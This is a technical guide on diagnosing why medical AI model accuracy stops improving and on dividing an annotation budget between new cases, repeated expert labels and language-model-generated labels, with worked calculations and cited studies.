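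## Why accuracy stops rising, and how to tell the causes apart

When accuracy has stopped rising, adding cases from another hospital can raise it again, but only if it stopped because such cases were missing. Accuracy also levels off when the records lack the information needed for a diagnosis, when labels are wrong, when the model or the training method can't make use of more cases, and when the test set is too easy or too small to show an improvement. Adding more randomly chosen cases would do little to fix most of these problems.

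### Patients whose pattern is missing from the training set

Suppose every patient has one of a fixed list of disease patterns, such as typical pneumonia or pneumonia with heart failure, and pattern i makes up a share pᵢ of patients. One random training case misses pattern i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so n independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The next patient has pattern i with probability pᵢ. Multiplying these two probabilities and adding up the results for all patterns gives the expected share of future patients whose pattern the training set lacks:

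unseen share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Coverage is 1 minus this share. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same sum as the learning curve of a simple learner that remembers the right answer for every pattern it has seen and fails on all others.

Suppose a clinic sees ten common patterns that each make up 9% of cases and ten rare ones that each make up 1%. After n random cases, the unseen share is 0.9 × 0.91ⁿ for the common patterns plus 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ for the rare ones. After 50 cases, that is 0.8% + 6.1%, or 6.9%. The last column of the table shows the result if the developer instead draws half the cases from each group.

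| Training cases | Unseen share, random cases | Unseen share, half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| 50 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.5% | under 0.001% |

A set of 100 cases, half with common patterns and half with rare ones, covers as many patients as 300 random cases. With 50 cases, the same split is no better than random sampling, because it misses common patterns that make up 6.5% of patients, which cancels the gain on rare ones.

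*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a formula for the best mix of cases in a set of any size. For this clinic, the best mix is 29% rare cases in a set of 50, which leaves 4.6% of patients unseen, and 39% in a set of 100. With 21 cases or fewer, the best mix has no rare cases. As the set grows, the best mix approaches equal numbers of every pattern. The formula counts every patient equally, so a clinic should still include a rare disease that is dangerous to miss.

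Poor coverage of case patterns can easily look like a plateau. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 90% of patients whose pattern it has seen and none of the others. Its accuracy is 83.8% after 50 random cases, 86.7% after 100 and 89.6% after 300. Tripling the training set from 100 cases adds 2.9 points, which is about the margin of error with 500 test patients. After 300 cases, better coverage can add only 0.4 points, and the model would still misdiagnose 10% of patients, which must have other causes.

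### Estimating the unseen share

A developer doesn't know how common each pattern is, but can estimate the unseen share from the patterns that appear exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

estimated unseen share = patterns seen exactly once / n

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the same definition to study false statements by language models. The estimate works because pattern i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding over all patterns gives almost the same sum as before, with n − 1 in place of n. At the clinic above, 100 random cases would contain an average of 3.7 patterns that appear exactly once, giving an estimate of 3.7%.

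The estimate is rough for small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of up to 8 percentage points with 100 cases and 2.5 with 1,000. It can distinguish an unseen share of 20% from one of 2%, but not 2% from 1%. Even if every pattern in the set appears more than once, the set may still be incomplete. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible mix of patterns.

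The sample also has to be a random or consecutive series of the clinic's patients, not a training set enriched with rare cases. The developer should count patients instead of images, because if every case appeared twice, no pattern would have only one case and the estimate would be zero. Defining the patterns so narrowly that every patient is unique would raise it to 100%.

### Why many rare patterns make a long, slow curve

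If all patterns are equally common, coverage improves quickly and then stops. With 20 patterns, every 20 extra cases cover about 64% of the patterns not yet seen. But real diseases have a few common patterns and very many rare ones.

Hutter showed that a long tail of rare patterns can produce a power law. If the second most common pattern is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the share of cases whose pattern is missing from the training set falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. That share is about 6.9% after 100 cases, 3.5% after 400 and 1.7% after 1,600. This is the power law used earlier for forecasting, with c = 0.5.

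*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an example with a longer tail, in which the second pattern is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on for 50,000 patterns. In a sample of 50,000 cases, about 17% are the only example of their pattern. The sum above gives an unseen share of 57% after 500 cases, 37% after 5,000 and 17% after 50,000. Each tenfold increase covers another 20% of patients, but a developer who adds 500 cases to a set of 5,000 would gain less than 1 point of coverage and might conclude that accuracy had stopped rising.

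When a training set has n cases, the patterns that matter most are those that affect about one patient in n. The set already contains most of the more common patterns, and the much rarer ones affect too few patients to change the accuracy score. A developer with 1,000 cases should therefore look for patterns that affect roughly one patient in 1,000.

Novikov shows that differences in how fast a model learns different features can produce a power-law curve of exactly the same shape as rare patterns do, so the curve alone doesn't prove that rare patterns are the cause. A better check is to group the test patients by how many training cases share their pattern. If rare patterns are the cause, errors will be concentrated among patients with few or no matching cases, and adding cases like theirs will help more than adding random ones. In ConfiDx, every subset included all 12 diseases, so missing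 diseases can't explain the shape of its curve, although missing presentations of those diseases might.

### When one example is not enough

The calculations so far assume that a model learns a pattern from one example. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes a stricter assumption, that a model learns a pattern only when the pattern's frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/n. In effect, every pattern needs the same minimum number of examples.

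Suppose the model needs five examples to learn a pattern. At the clinic above, the share of patients whose pattern has fewer than five random training cases is 14% after 100 cases, 10.0% after 150, 9.5% after 200, 8.2% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000. The curve is nearly flat between 150 and 200 cases because the model has learned the common patterns but has seen few of the rare ones five times. A developer who stopped there would miss most of the later improvement.

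The stricter assumption also changes when seeking out rare cases helps. With 100 cases drawn half from each group, 43% of patients have a pattern with fewer than five examples, three times the share when cases are drawn at random. With 300 cases drawn half from each group, the share is under 0.1%. A small training set spread over too many patterns can leave the model with too few examples of any of them.

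A fine-tuned model may handle some patterns that are missing from its training set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new combinations. If this holds for diagnosis, a model trained on two unusual findings in separate patients might recognise a patient who has both. The base model may also have learned about a disease before fine-tuning. The unseen share is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, though it is still useful for deciding what to collect.

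### Information missing from the record

If two diseases look identical in the records, a model can't learn to tell them apart, no matter how many records it is trained on. When this is the problem, different models fail on the same patients, and so do specialists given the same information.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested for this in magnified photographs of skin growths. They fine-tuned five kinds of image network and found the images that all five misclassified when those images were held out of training. Then they shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times to see how many shared errors chance would produce. If five networks each misclassified 15% of images independently, all five would fail on fewer than one image in 10,000. The networks shared significantly more errors than expected by chance.

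Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The table gives the agreement as kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Agreement | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority diagnosis with the label | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Dermatologists with one another | 0.28 | 0.46 |

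On the control images, the majority diagnosis matched the labels better than the dermatologists matched one another. On the difficult images the opposite was true, which suggests that the dermatologists often agreed on a diagnosis other than the label. Either those growths look like another disease, or some of the labels are wrong. The researchers chose these images because the networks disagreed with the labels, so the set probably contains a disproportionate number of labelling errors.

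Cino and colleagues name poor image quality as a primary cause. But the dermatologists had trouble with only 18 of the 270 images because of blur or poor quality, so this affected at most a tenth of the difficult images.

A developer can check for missing information by having specialists diagnose the failed cases twice, first from the model's input alone and then from the full chart. If they succeed only with the full chart, the remedy is to give the model whatever made the difference, such as a blood test, an earlier scan or a sharper image. If they fail both times, the label needs checking.

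### Disagreement between experts

Many test sets use a panel's majority vote as the correct answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that another expert's expected accuracy on such a test is the rate at which experts agree with the majority. If all experts agree on 70% of cases, four out of five agree on 20%, and three out of five agree on 10%, the expected accuracy is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 92%.

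They tested this by having three radiologists read 500 chest X-rays that five others had labelled. When all five labellers agreed, the three averaged 95% accuracy. When the labellers split three to two, accuracy fell to 63%, close to the predicted 60%.

The agreement rate predicts how well an individual expert will score, but a model can exceed it. Suppose 60% of radiologists would report a finding on a particular kind of X-ray. The majority of a five-person panel would report it 68% of the time. Another radiologist would match the panel's majority about 54% of the time, while a model that always reported the finding would match it 68% of the time. A model can therefore score higher than individual experts on disputed cases without being better at recognising disease.

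Disputed cases can also hide a model's weaknesses. Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on tubes, pacemakers and other devices on the X-rays. When all the labellers agreed, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98, more than 0.22 above either model's. When the labellers were split, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 and the models scored about 0.76. Averaging both groups of cases would make the models look much closer to radiologists than they are when the labellers agree.

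The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each level of agreement. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024), an earlier version of the skin study described above, reports accuracy this way for the unadapted model. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the model's first three.

| Labelling dermatologists | Model, clinicians' photos | Dermatologists, clinicians' photos | Model, patients' photos | Dermatologists, patients' photos |
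|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

On clinicians' photographs, the model matched dermatologists on disputed cases but was 10 points behind on clear ones, so it had the most room to improve on the clear cases. On patients' photographs, it was 11 to 23 points behind at every level of agreement, so disagreement can't be the main limit on its accuracy there.

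### Wrong labels

Wrong test labels lower the highest possible score and shrink every improvement. If a share e of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a real improvement from 80% to 90% is measured as a rise from 74% to 82%. If 40% are wrong, the same improvement is measured as a rise from 56% to 58%, which is too small to detect with most test sets.

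To check the test labels, specialists can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. Relabelling only the cases the model got wrong means less relabelling, but it can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the model and the label made the same mistake.

Random errors in training labels do less damage to common patterns, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Consistent errors don't cancel out this way. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists marked the visible signs of a common skin cancer on 204 images. Three of them nearly agreed with each other on 74% to 78% of the images, but the fourth nearly agreed with them on only 47% to 52%. Models also differed depending on whose labels they learned from. For one sign, a model trained on combined labels made 28 detections that a model trained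 on one dermatologist's labels missed, while the second model made only six that the first missed. More cases labeled by the same dermatologist would have reinforced that dermatologist's labeling habits.

Software that deletes suspicious training cases can reduce coverage. Feldman explains that a learning algorithm can't tell a single mislabelled case from a single correct case of a rare pattern, because nothing else in the training set resembles either. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, makes the same point. Having a specialist re-read such cases is safer than having software remove them.

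To find out whether errors in the training labels are causing a plateau, the developer can have a few hundred labels corrected, then train one copy of the model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. If the second copy is clearly better on a clean test set, correcting labels may help more than adding cases.

### A limited model, or one that overfits

Novikov divides a model's avoidable error into two parts. Approximation error remains even with the best possible training of that kind of model, and more cases don't reduce it. Estimation error comes from having too few cases and shrinks as the training set grows.

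Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy gives a rough idea of which part is larger. If a model scores 82% on its training cases and 80% on new patients, more cases of the same kind will help little. The cause could be a frozen encoder, a small model, wrong labels, missing information or too little training. To test the first two, the developer can keep the cases the same and either fine-tune all the weights or start from a stronger base model. In Phuntsho and colleagues' nodule experiment, full fine-tuning brought a large gain with no extra labels.

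A score of 100% on training cases and 80% on new patients suggests overfitting, but poor coverage of case types produces the same gap. Feldman notes that image networks often score 95% to 100% on their training images and only 50% to 80% on new ones. Some memorisation is useful, because when a pattern has only one training example, the model must memorise that example to learn it. In Feldman's example with 50,000 patterns and ten possible answers, a model that didn't memorise these single examples would lose about 7 points of accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

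Language models can memorise patient records while getting better at diagnosis. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut health system. Diagnostic accuracy improved, but the models also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected patient information, which is a serious privacy problem.

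Validation accuracy that falls as training continues is a clearer sign of harmful overfitting. The developer can then stop training earlier, or try training fewer weights or penalizing large ones more strongly. If accuracy falls as distinct cases are added, as it did at 10,000 notes in Yao and colleagues' eviction study, the new cases are also worth checking, because more varied data normally make overfitting less likely.

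### DiagAgent and the limits of a training method

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, found a plateau that a different training method could overcome. They used 15,324 cases from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, to train language models to order tests for a patient and then give a diagnosis. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate a reference sequence of tests and the final diagnosis. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 750 test patients peaked at 45.3% after about three epochs, and training for ten brought no gain.

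The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the same cases to train models called DiagAgent. The model first learned the answer format from 1,000 selected cases. It then chose its own tests, and a second language model, DiagGym, generated a result for each one. The reward depended on whether the diagnosis was correct, how well the tests matched those in the patient's record, and whether the model finished within 12 turns. Accuracy rose to 61.5%.

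| Base model | No fine-tuning | Supervised, 1,000 cases | Supervised, all cases | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 36.1% | 45.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 32.0% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.9% | 35.5% | 47.6% | 62.7% |

The plateau at 45.3% appeared as training ran for more epochs, not as cases were added. More cases might have raised accuracy further, since supervised accuracy was 9 to 15 points higher with all the cases than with 1,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain averaged about 2.3 points per doubling of the number of cases. At that rate, supervised training would need more than 100 times as many cases to match reinforcement learning. This is a crude forecast from two training-set sizes, but it shows how much labelling a change of method can save.

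The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning somewhat. DiagGym was trained on 114,239 patient records, so the method drew on far more data than the 15,324 cases. DiagGym also receives the final diagnosis before it generates a test result, so its results may point to the answer more clearly than real ones would. It also supplied the test results when the models were evaluated, and only the models trained by reinforcement learning had been trained with it.

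The choice of base model also mattered. Reinforcement learning beat full supervised training by 16 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Doubling the size of the Qwen model added 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

A less drastic change is to lower the learning rate. Novikov cites a standard result that, under simplified conditions, training with a constant learning rate stops improving at an error proportional to that rate. If accuracy has levelled off during training, a few more epochs at a tenth of the rate can help test whether the learning rate is the cause, with little extra compute.

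### A test set that is too easy or too small

If a model already gets 495 of 500 test patients right, better training can add at most 1 percentage point. Khan and colleagues' tuberculosis models were close to this limit. The remedy is to test on harder patients, such as those with early disease, or on patients from another hospital. If models trained on two different set sizes then differ in accuracy, the original test caused the plateau.

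If the test set may be too small, the confidence interval around the difference in accuracy between two training-set sizes shows whether the curve is flat. An interval from −1 to +4 percentage points is compatible with a useful gain, so the test needs more patients. An interval from −0.3 to +0.4 points is good evidence of a plateau on that test.

### Whether a model has reached the lowest possible error

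Some error would remain even with unlimited cases and a perfect model. If 70% of patients with identical records have disease A and the other 30% have disease B, a model does best by always answering A for them, and it is still wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all patients is the Bayes error, or irreducible error. If 20% of a clinic's patients have such records and the best answer for the rest is wrong 2% of the time, the Bayes error is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6%, and no model can exceed 92.4% accuracy.

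*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) describes a simple way to estimate this limit for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Several people label each case, and the developer calculates the share of labels in the minority for each case, then averages those shares across all cases. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines when this method gives inaccurate estimates.

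With few labels per case, the estimate is too low. For the records with a 70% chance of disease A, the true value is 30%, but the method gives 0% on average with one label per case, 21% with three and 25% with five. The developer would then think the model could still improve when it couldn't. The number of cases matters too. Even with exact probabilities for 1,000 cases, the mathematical guarantee would locate the limit only to within about 2 percentage points.

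The people who label the cases must also have the same information as the model. Ushio and colleagues give an example from everyday photographs in which the estimated lower limit on error was higher than an existing model's error, which should be impossible. The labellers had judged shrunken images, while the original labels were based on the full-size ones. A model that appears to beat the limit may also have had test cases in its training data.

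Even well-calibrated model probabilities can't replace these labels. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a 10% probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated and imply a Bayes error of 10%, yet the disease might be obvious on every scan. Doctors can also all agree on a label and be wrong, so biopsy results or later outcomes are better where they exist.

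A strong case that a model has reached the limit would need all of these results:

1. The model's error matches an estimate from many independent labels per case, or from confirmed outcomes in many patients with near-identical records.
2. Different base models, including larger ones with all weights trainable, level off at the same accuracy, and so do different training methods.
3. Adding cases of rare or difficult patterns doesn't help.
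4. Specialists with the same information do no better, even on cases with undisputed labels.

Matching clinicians' performance satisfies only part of the fourth condition, so it is not enough to support Archer's claim about the lung nodule model. Archer also told RSNA that performance depends heavily on the measured features. The error limit applies only to the information the model receives, so adding an earlier scan of the same nodule could lower it.

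### From symptom to remedy

It makes sense to examine the test labels, the confidence intervals and the pattern of errors first, because these checks use the existing model and test set. Several causes can also be present at once. For example, a training set may have few rare cases and wrong labels for those few, so accuracy may not rise until the developer fixes both problems.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
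|---|---|---|---|
| The interval around the difference includes a useful gain | Test set too small | Compare the models on more patients | Enlarge the test set |
| Very few errors remain at any training-set size | Test set too easy | Test on harder or external patients | Add such patients to the test set |
| Specialists often side with the model against the label | Wrong test labels | Relabel a random sample blind | Correct the test set |
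| Errors occur mainly where experts disagree | Disputed diagnoses | Score each level of agreement separately | Use larger panels or confirmed outcomes |
| Different models and specialists fail on the same records | Missing information | Give specialists the full chart | Add the missing results or better images |
| Errors occur mainly in patterns with few training cases | Poor coverage | Compare targeted cases with the same number of random ones | Collect the missing patterns |
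| The model repeats the labellers' habitual mistakes | Wrong training labels | Train on original and corrected labels | Correct the affected diagnoses |
| Accuracy is equally low on training and test cases | Frozen or small model | Train all weights, or a stronger base model, on the same cases | Keep whichever model does better |
| Validation accuracy falls during training | Overfitting | Stop earlier or train fewer weights | Keep the settings with the best validation score |
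| More epochs don't help, but another method does | Training method | Try a lower learning rate or reinforcement learning on the same cases | Change the method before buying more labels |

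## Dividing an annotation budget

Some remedies for a plateau, such as a lower learning rate or a stronger base model, need no new labels. The rest require the same money and specialists, so a developer may have to choose among labeling 500 more cases, getting second opinions on existing ones, searching for rare patients, and enlarging the test set.

### What a labelled case costs

Someone has to retrieve each case record and remove anything that identifies the patient before an expert sees it. The expert can then take from seconds to hours to read the case, depending on what the label contains.

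Copying facts from a written report is quick. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, timed eight radiologists as they filled in 14 fields from reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists took about 40 seconds per report, which cost €0.42 in wages.

Marking images takes longer. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, specialists spent an average of 3.5 minutes per patient outlining defects on lung scans, although half the cases took 1.7 minutes or less. Doctors annotating brain MRI slices for *S-Chain* (2025) needed about five minutes per slice. For *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a junior radiologist spent 1.5 hours per CT scan correcting liver outlines drawn by software, and a senior radiologist spent another half hour checking them. Writing new cases takes even longer. For *ClinConsensus*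 (2026), doctors spent 8 to 16 hours writing each test case, and reviewers spent another 2 to 4 hours on it.

Annotators' pay varies almost as much as the time they take. *ProMedical* (2026) reports paying doctors $4 for a half-hour comparison of two answers, or $8 an hour. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts earned $22 to $35 an hour and took 20 minutes per item, or about $7 to $12 per item. Fink and colleagues' radiologists cost about €37 an hour. A developer should time a local specialist on 20 or 30 cases before planning a budget.

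Annotators' skill and availability may limit a project more than money does. Five of the eight trainee specialists who started on the lung scans dropped out because of poor annotations or scheduling conflicts. In *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025), two neuroradiologists took six months to label about 3,000 brain MRI reports as normal or abnormal.

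For rare diseases, the budget also has to cover finding the patients. Suppose one patient in 200 has the disease, and a specialist who earns $120 an hour takes 40 seconds to check a report. Finding one patient then costs about $267. A language model could screen the reports first, at about $0.02 each. If it flags 95% of the patients with the disease and 2% of the others, the specialist checks only about five reports in every 200, and the total cost falls to about $11 per patient found. The patients it misses may be the ones with unusual descriptions, so a small random sample of the reports it didn't flag is worth checking too.

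### Paying for a reliable test set

The test set needs better labels than the training set, because errors in it distort every later decision. The damage is greatest for uncommon diseases. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had the disease. If the labeller catches every real case but wrongly labels 10% of the healthy patients as diseased, the test set has 1,900 positive labels. A perfect model agrees with only 1,000 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this result for a 5% false-positive rate, but its results section and the arithmetic give 10%. At 5%, the measured sensitivity would be 69%.)

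Skipping fine-tuning doesn't remove the need for labelled reports. Agarwal and colleagues gave a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.0 70B, written instructions and six examples, and it matched their fine-tuned models on reports from the same hospital. But they used 1,264 labelled reports to refine the instructions and check the results.

Using cheaper labels only for training can save money. For *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*, two expert radiologists outlined tumours in the test patients from scratch and settled their disagreements. For the training patients, software drew the first outlines, trainees corrected them, and the experts made the final changes.

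### The price of a gain

Suppose each labelled case costs $50 and accuracy follows the example learning curve used earlier for forecasting, AUROC = 0.95 − 0.5/√n. Going from 100 to 400 cases costs $15,000 and adds 0.025, or $6,000 per 0.01 of AUROC. Going from 400 to 1,600 costs $60,000 and adds 0.0125, or $48,000 per 0.01. On this curve, the cost per 0.01 rises eightfold with every fourfold increase in cases.

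An improvement in AUROC is hard to value directly because a better ranking benefits patients only if it changes a decision. The developer first has to choose the threshold the clinic would use, then estimate how many more cases the model would detect or how many false alarms it would avoid.

The table does this for a clinic that sees 200 patients with the disease each year and will use the model for three years. It assumes that the clinic sets specificity at 90% and that the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with the disease and one for those without.

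| Training cases | Added cost | Price of 0.01 AUROC | Sensitivity | Extra patients found | Cost per extra patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 400 | $15,000 | $6,000 | 70% to 77% | 43 | about $350 |
| 400 to 1,600 | $60,000 | $48,000 | 77% to 81% | 23 | about $2,600 |
| 1,600 to 6,400 | $240,000 | $384,000 | 81% to 83% | 12 | about $20,000 |

The clinic can decide when to stop adding cases once it sets the most it would pay for one more diagnosis. If its limit is $5,000, it should buy the first two steps and stop at 1,600 cases. For a clinic with 20 such patients a year, each extra diagnosis would cost ten times as much, so it should stop at 400. Neither clinic should count a diagnosis as extra if its doctors would have made it anyway.

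The clinic should fix this amount before seeing the results, because once it has spent $60,000 it will be tempted to judge the next gain worthwhile. Buying one doubling at a time and refitting the curve after each is also safer. If two plausible curves give different prices, the purchase should be worthwhile even at the higher one.

### More cases or better labels

A wrong label does more harm than a missing one, because the model has to unlearn it from correct labels elsewhere. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) cites a mathematical bound, due to Angluin, in which the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of yes-or-no labels that are wrong at random. Turned around, n such labels are worth roughly

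n(1 − 2e)²

correct ones. At an error rate of 20%, one label is worth 0.36 of a correct label. If three people read each case and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 10.4% and the label is worth 0.63. But three readings cost three times as much as one, and spending them on three different cases would give 3 × 0.36, or 1.08. When cases are free and only readings cost money, single readings win.

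Repeated readings become the better use of the budget when cases themselves are expensive, because a second reading doesn't require another patient. The next table shows how much a case must cost to obtain, measured in readings, for this to happen. In the last column, a third expert reads only the cases on which the first two disagree. This gives the same majority decision as three readings of every case, but takes only about 2.3 readings per case at a 20% error rate.

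| Error rate | Value of one reading | Value of a majority of three | Break-even case cost, always three readings | Break-even case cost, third reading only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 9.1 readings | 4.5 readings |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 readings | 2.0 readings |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 readings | 0.8 readings |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 reading | 0.4 readings |

For example, if a biopsy-confirmed scan costs $100 to obtain and $20 to read, obtaining it costs as much as five readings. Repeated reading is then worth the cost at any error rate in the table, provided the third expert reads only the cases on which the first two disagree. Agarwal and colleagues used this system, and their third neuroradiologist settled only 5.1% of the reports.

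The formula comes from a worst-case guarantee, so it only roughly predicts how a neural network will behave. In *GreenRFM* (2026), a study of models that read medical scans and text, randomly flipping 20% of the training labels lowered average AUROC from 0.856 to 0.795 in the first stage of training. Flipping 40% lowered it to 0.529, barely better than guessing. Under the formula, each label is worth 0.36 of a correct one at the 20% rate and 0.04 at the 40% rate, which fits the steep fall. But after a second stage of training, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.775 at the 40% rate, so the damage also depends on the training method.

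Two studies reach different conclusions about whether to label examples more than once. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that it is better to label many examples once when examples are cheap and the labellers are good enough. *ActiveLab* (2023) reports that relabelling gave accuracy equal to or better than single labels, even with far more unlabelled examples than the budget could cover, and that it appeared vital when label noise exceeded 20%. ActiveLab's software chose which examples to relabel, which probably explains the difference, since repeating every label wastes most of the effort on labels that were already right.

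*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which included chest X-rays, found that labeling the same images repeatedly seemed to do little harm, even though it leaves fewer images to train on. On another of its datasets, though, repeated labels helped only with training methods designed for several annotators.

Re-reading only selected labels can save a lot of work. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 relabelled 24,434 chest CT reports from a public dataset for 18 abnormalities. It agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels, leaving about 16,000 disagreements among 440,000 labels. Radiologists reviewed a sample and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases, and in 91 of 99 cases concerning enlarged lymph nodes. Checking only the disagreements takes about a twenty-eighth of the effort of checking everything, but it misses errors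 that GPT-5.4 and the existing labels share. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes a similar way to save work, using a neural network to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong.

Second readings are also the better use of the budget when the errors are systematic, which the formula doesn't cover. The second reader needs different habits, ideally from training at another hospital, because colleagues who share a blind spot will make the same error and a majority vote among them won't correct it.

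A developer can test whether a particular task benefits more from additional cases or from repeated labels by using a design from *Clean or Annotate* (2021), which compares 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. A pilot could compare 300 cases labelled once with 100 labelled three times.

### Labels from existing reports

Hospitals already hold millions of scans with written radiology reports, which a language model can turn into labels at very little cost. In Fink and colleagues' study, labelling 2,923 reports cost about €1,230 with radiologists and an average of €2.60 with language models. The models labelled all 14 fields correctly in 85.1% of reports, compared with 95.0% for the radiologists. A hybrid system, which used fixed rules first and a language model only where the rules failed, reached 98.5% for €0.40.

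That comparison favours the hybrid. The researchers built the correct answers from the output of the same rules, and experts reviewed only the fields the rules flagged as invalid, so any mistake the rules didn't flag counted as correct. The reports also followed a template, and the costs leave out the work of writing the rules.

Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, compared human labels with cheaper labels from a language model. They fine-tuned small language models on 42 to 4,200 labelled radiology reports to recognise when a report rules out a finding. Models trained on human labels had a higher F1, by about 0.042 with small training sets and 0.022 with large ones. The person who labelled their training data also labelled the test set, which may have helped them.

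GPT-5.3 Chat's labels cost $0.018 per report, or about $76 for all 4,200. They were cheaper than manual labels at any wage above $0.64 to $1.50 an hour. Two less accurate labelling models produced training sets that were almost as good, so paying for the most accurate one brought little benefit.

Labels from reports can also train models that read images. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) describes image models trained on GPT-4o's labels for X-rays of the arm and shoulder. For elbows, AUROC averaged 0.80 but ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 across findings. The average was the same whether findings that GPT-4o had marked uncertain were counted as present or as absent.

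Two checks make such labels safer. The first is to compare a random sample with an expert's reading, as *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* did with 210 reports. A sample of that size can reveal a high overall error rate but may include only a few patients with each uncommon disease. The second is to re-read the reports labeled positive for rare findings. If 2% of patients have a finding and the language model wrongly flags 2% of the others, about half of its positive labels are wrong. In 1,000 reports, only about 40 would need re-reading, which takes a radiologist less than half an hour.

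Checking labels against radiology reports cannot correct the radiologist's own mistakes, so biopsy results or later records are worth their higher price for a disease that radiologists often miss.

### Language models as annotators and authors

Diagnostic notes need richer labels than scans do if the model is to explain its answers. For ConfiDx, Zhou and colleagues took the diagnoses from hospital records and used a group of language-model agents to mark most of the supporting evidence in the notes, following published diagnostic criteria. Experts checked that hiding some of this evidence did not change the diagnosis, and annotated a sample by hand to measure agreement. This division of labour is sensible because the most important label, the diagnosis, came from the patient's own doctors. However, the agents also annotated most of the test notes, so the explanation scores partly measure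 how well ConfiDx imitates the agents' annotations.

In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to expand a small set of expert-written examples on rare diseases. Clinicians wrote out the reasoning from evidence to diagnosis for 500 patient records. DeepSeek-R1 then used these and clinical guidelines to generate 20,000 more examples covering 157 rare diseases. GPT-4o screened them for contradictions and medical errors, and clinicians reviewed the doubtful ones. The 16,977 examples kept brought the total to 17,477.

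At half an hour per record, experts would need 250 hours to annotate 500 records and about 8,700 hours to annotate 17,477. Training on the full set improved accuracy by an average of 9.5% on records from the hospitals that had supplied training data, 7.9% on records from other hospitals, and 3.9% on cases described only by their main symptoms and signs.

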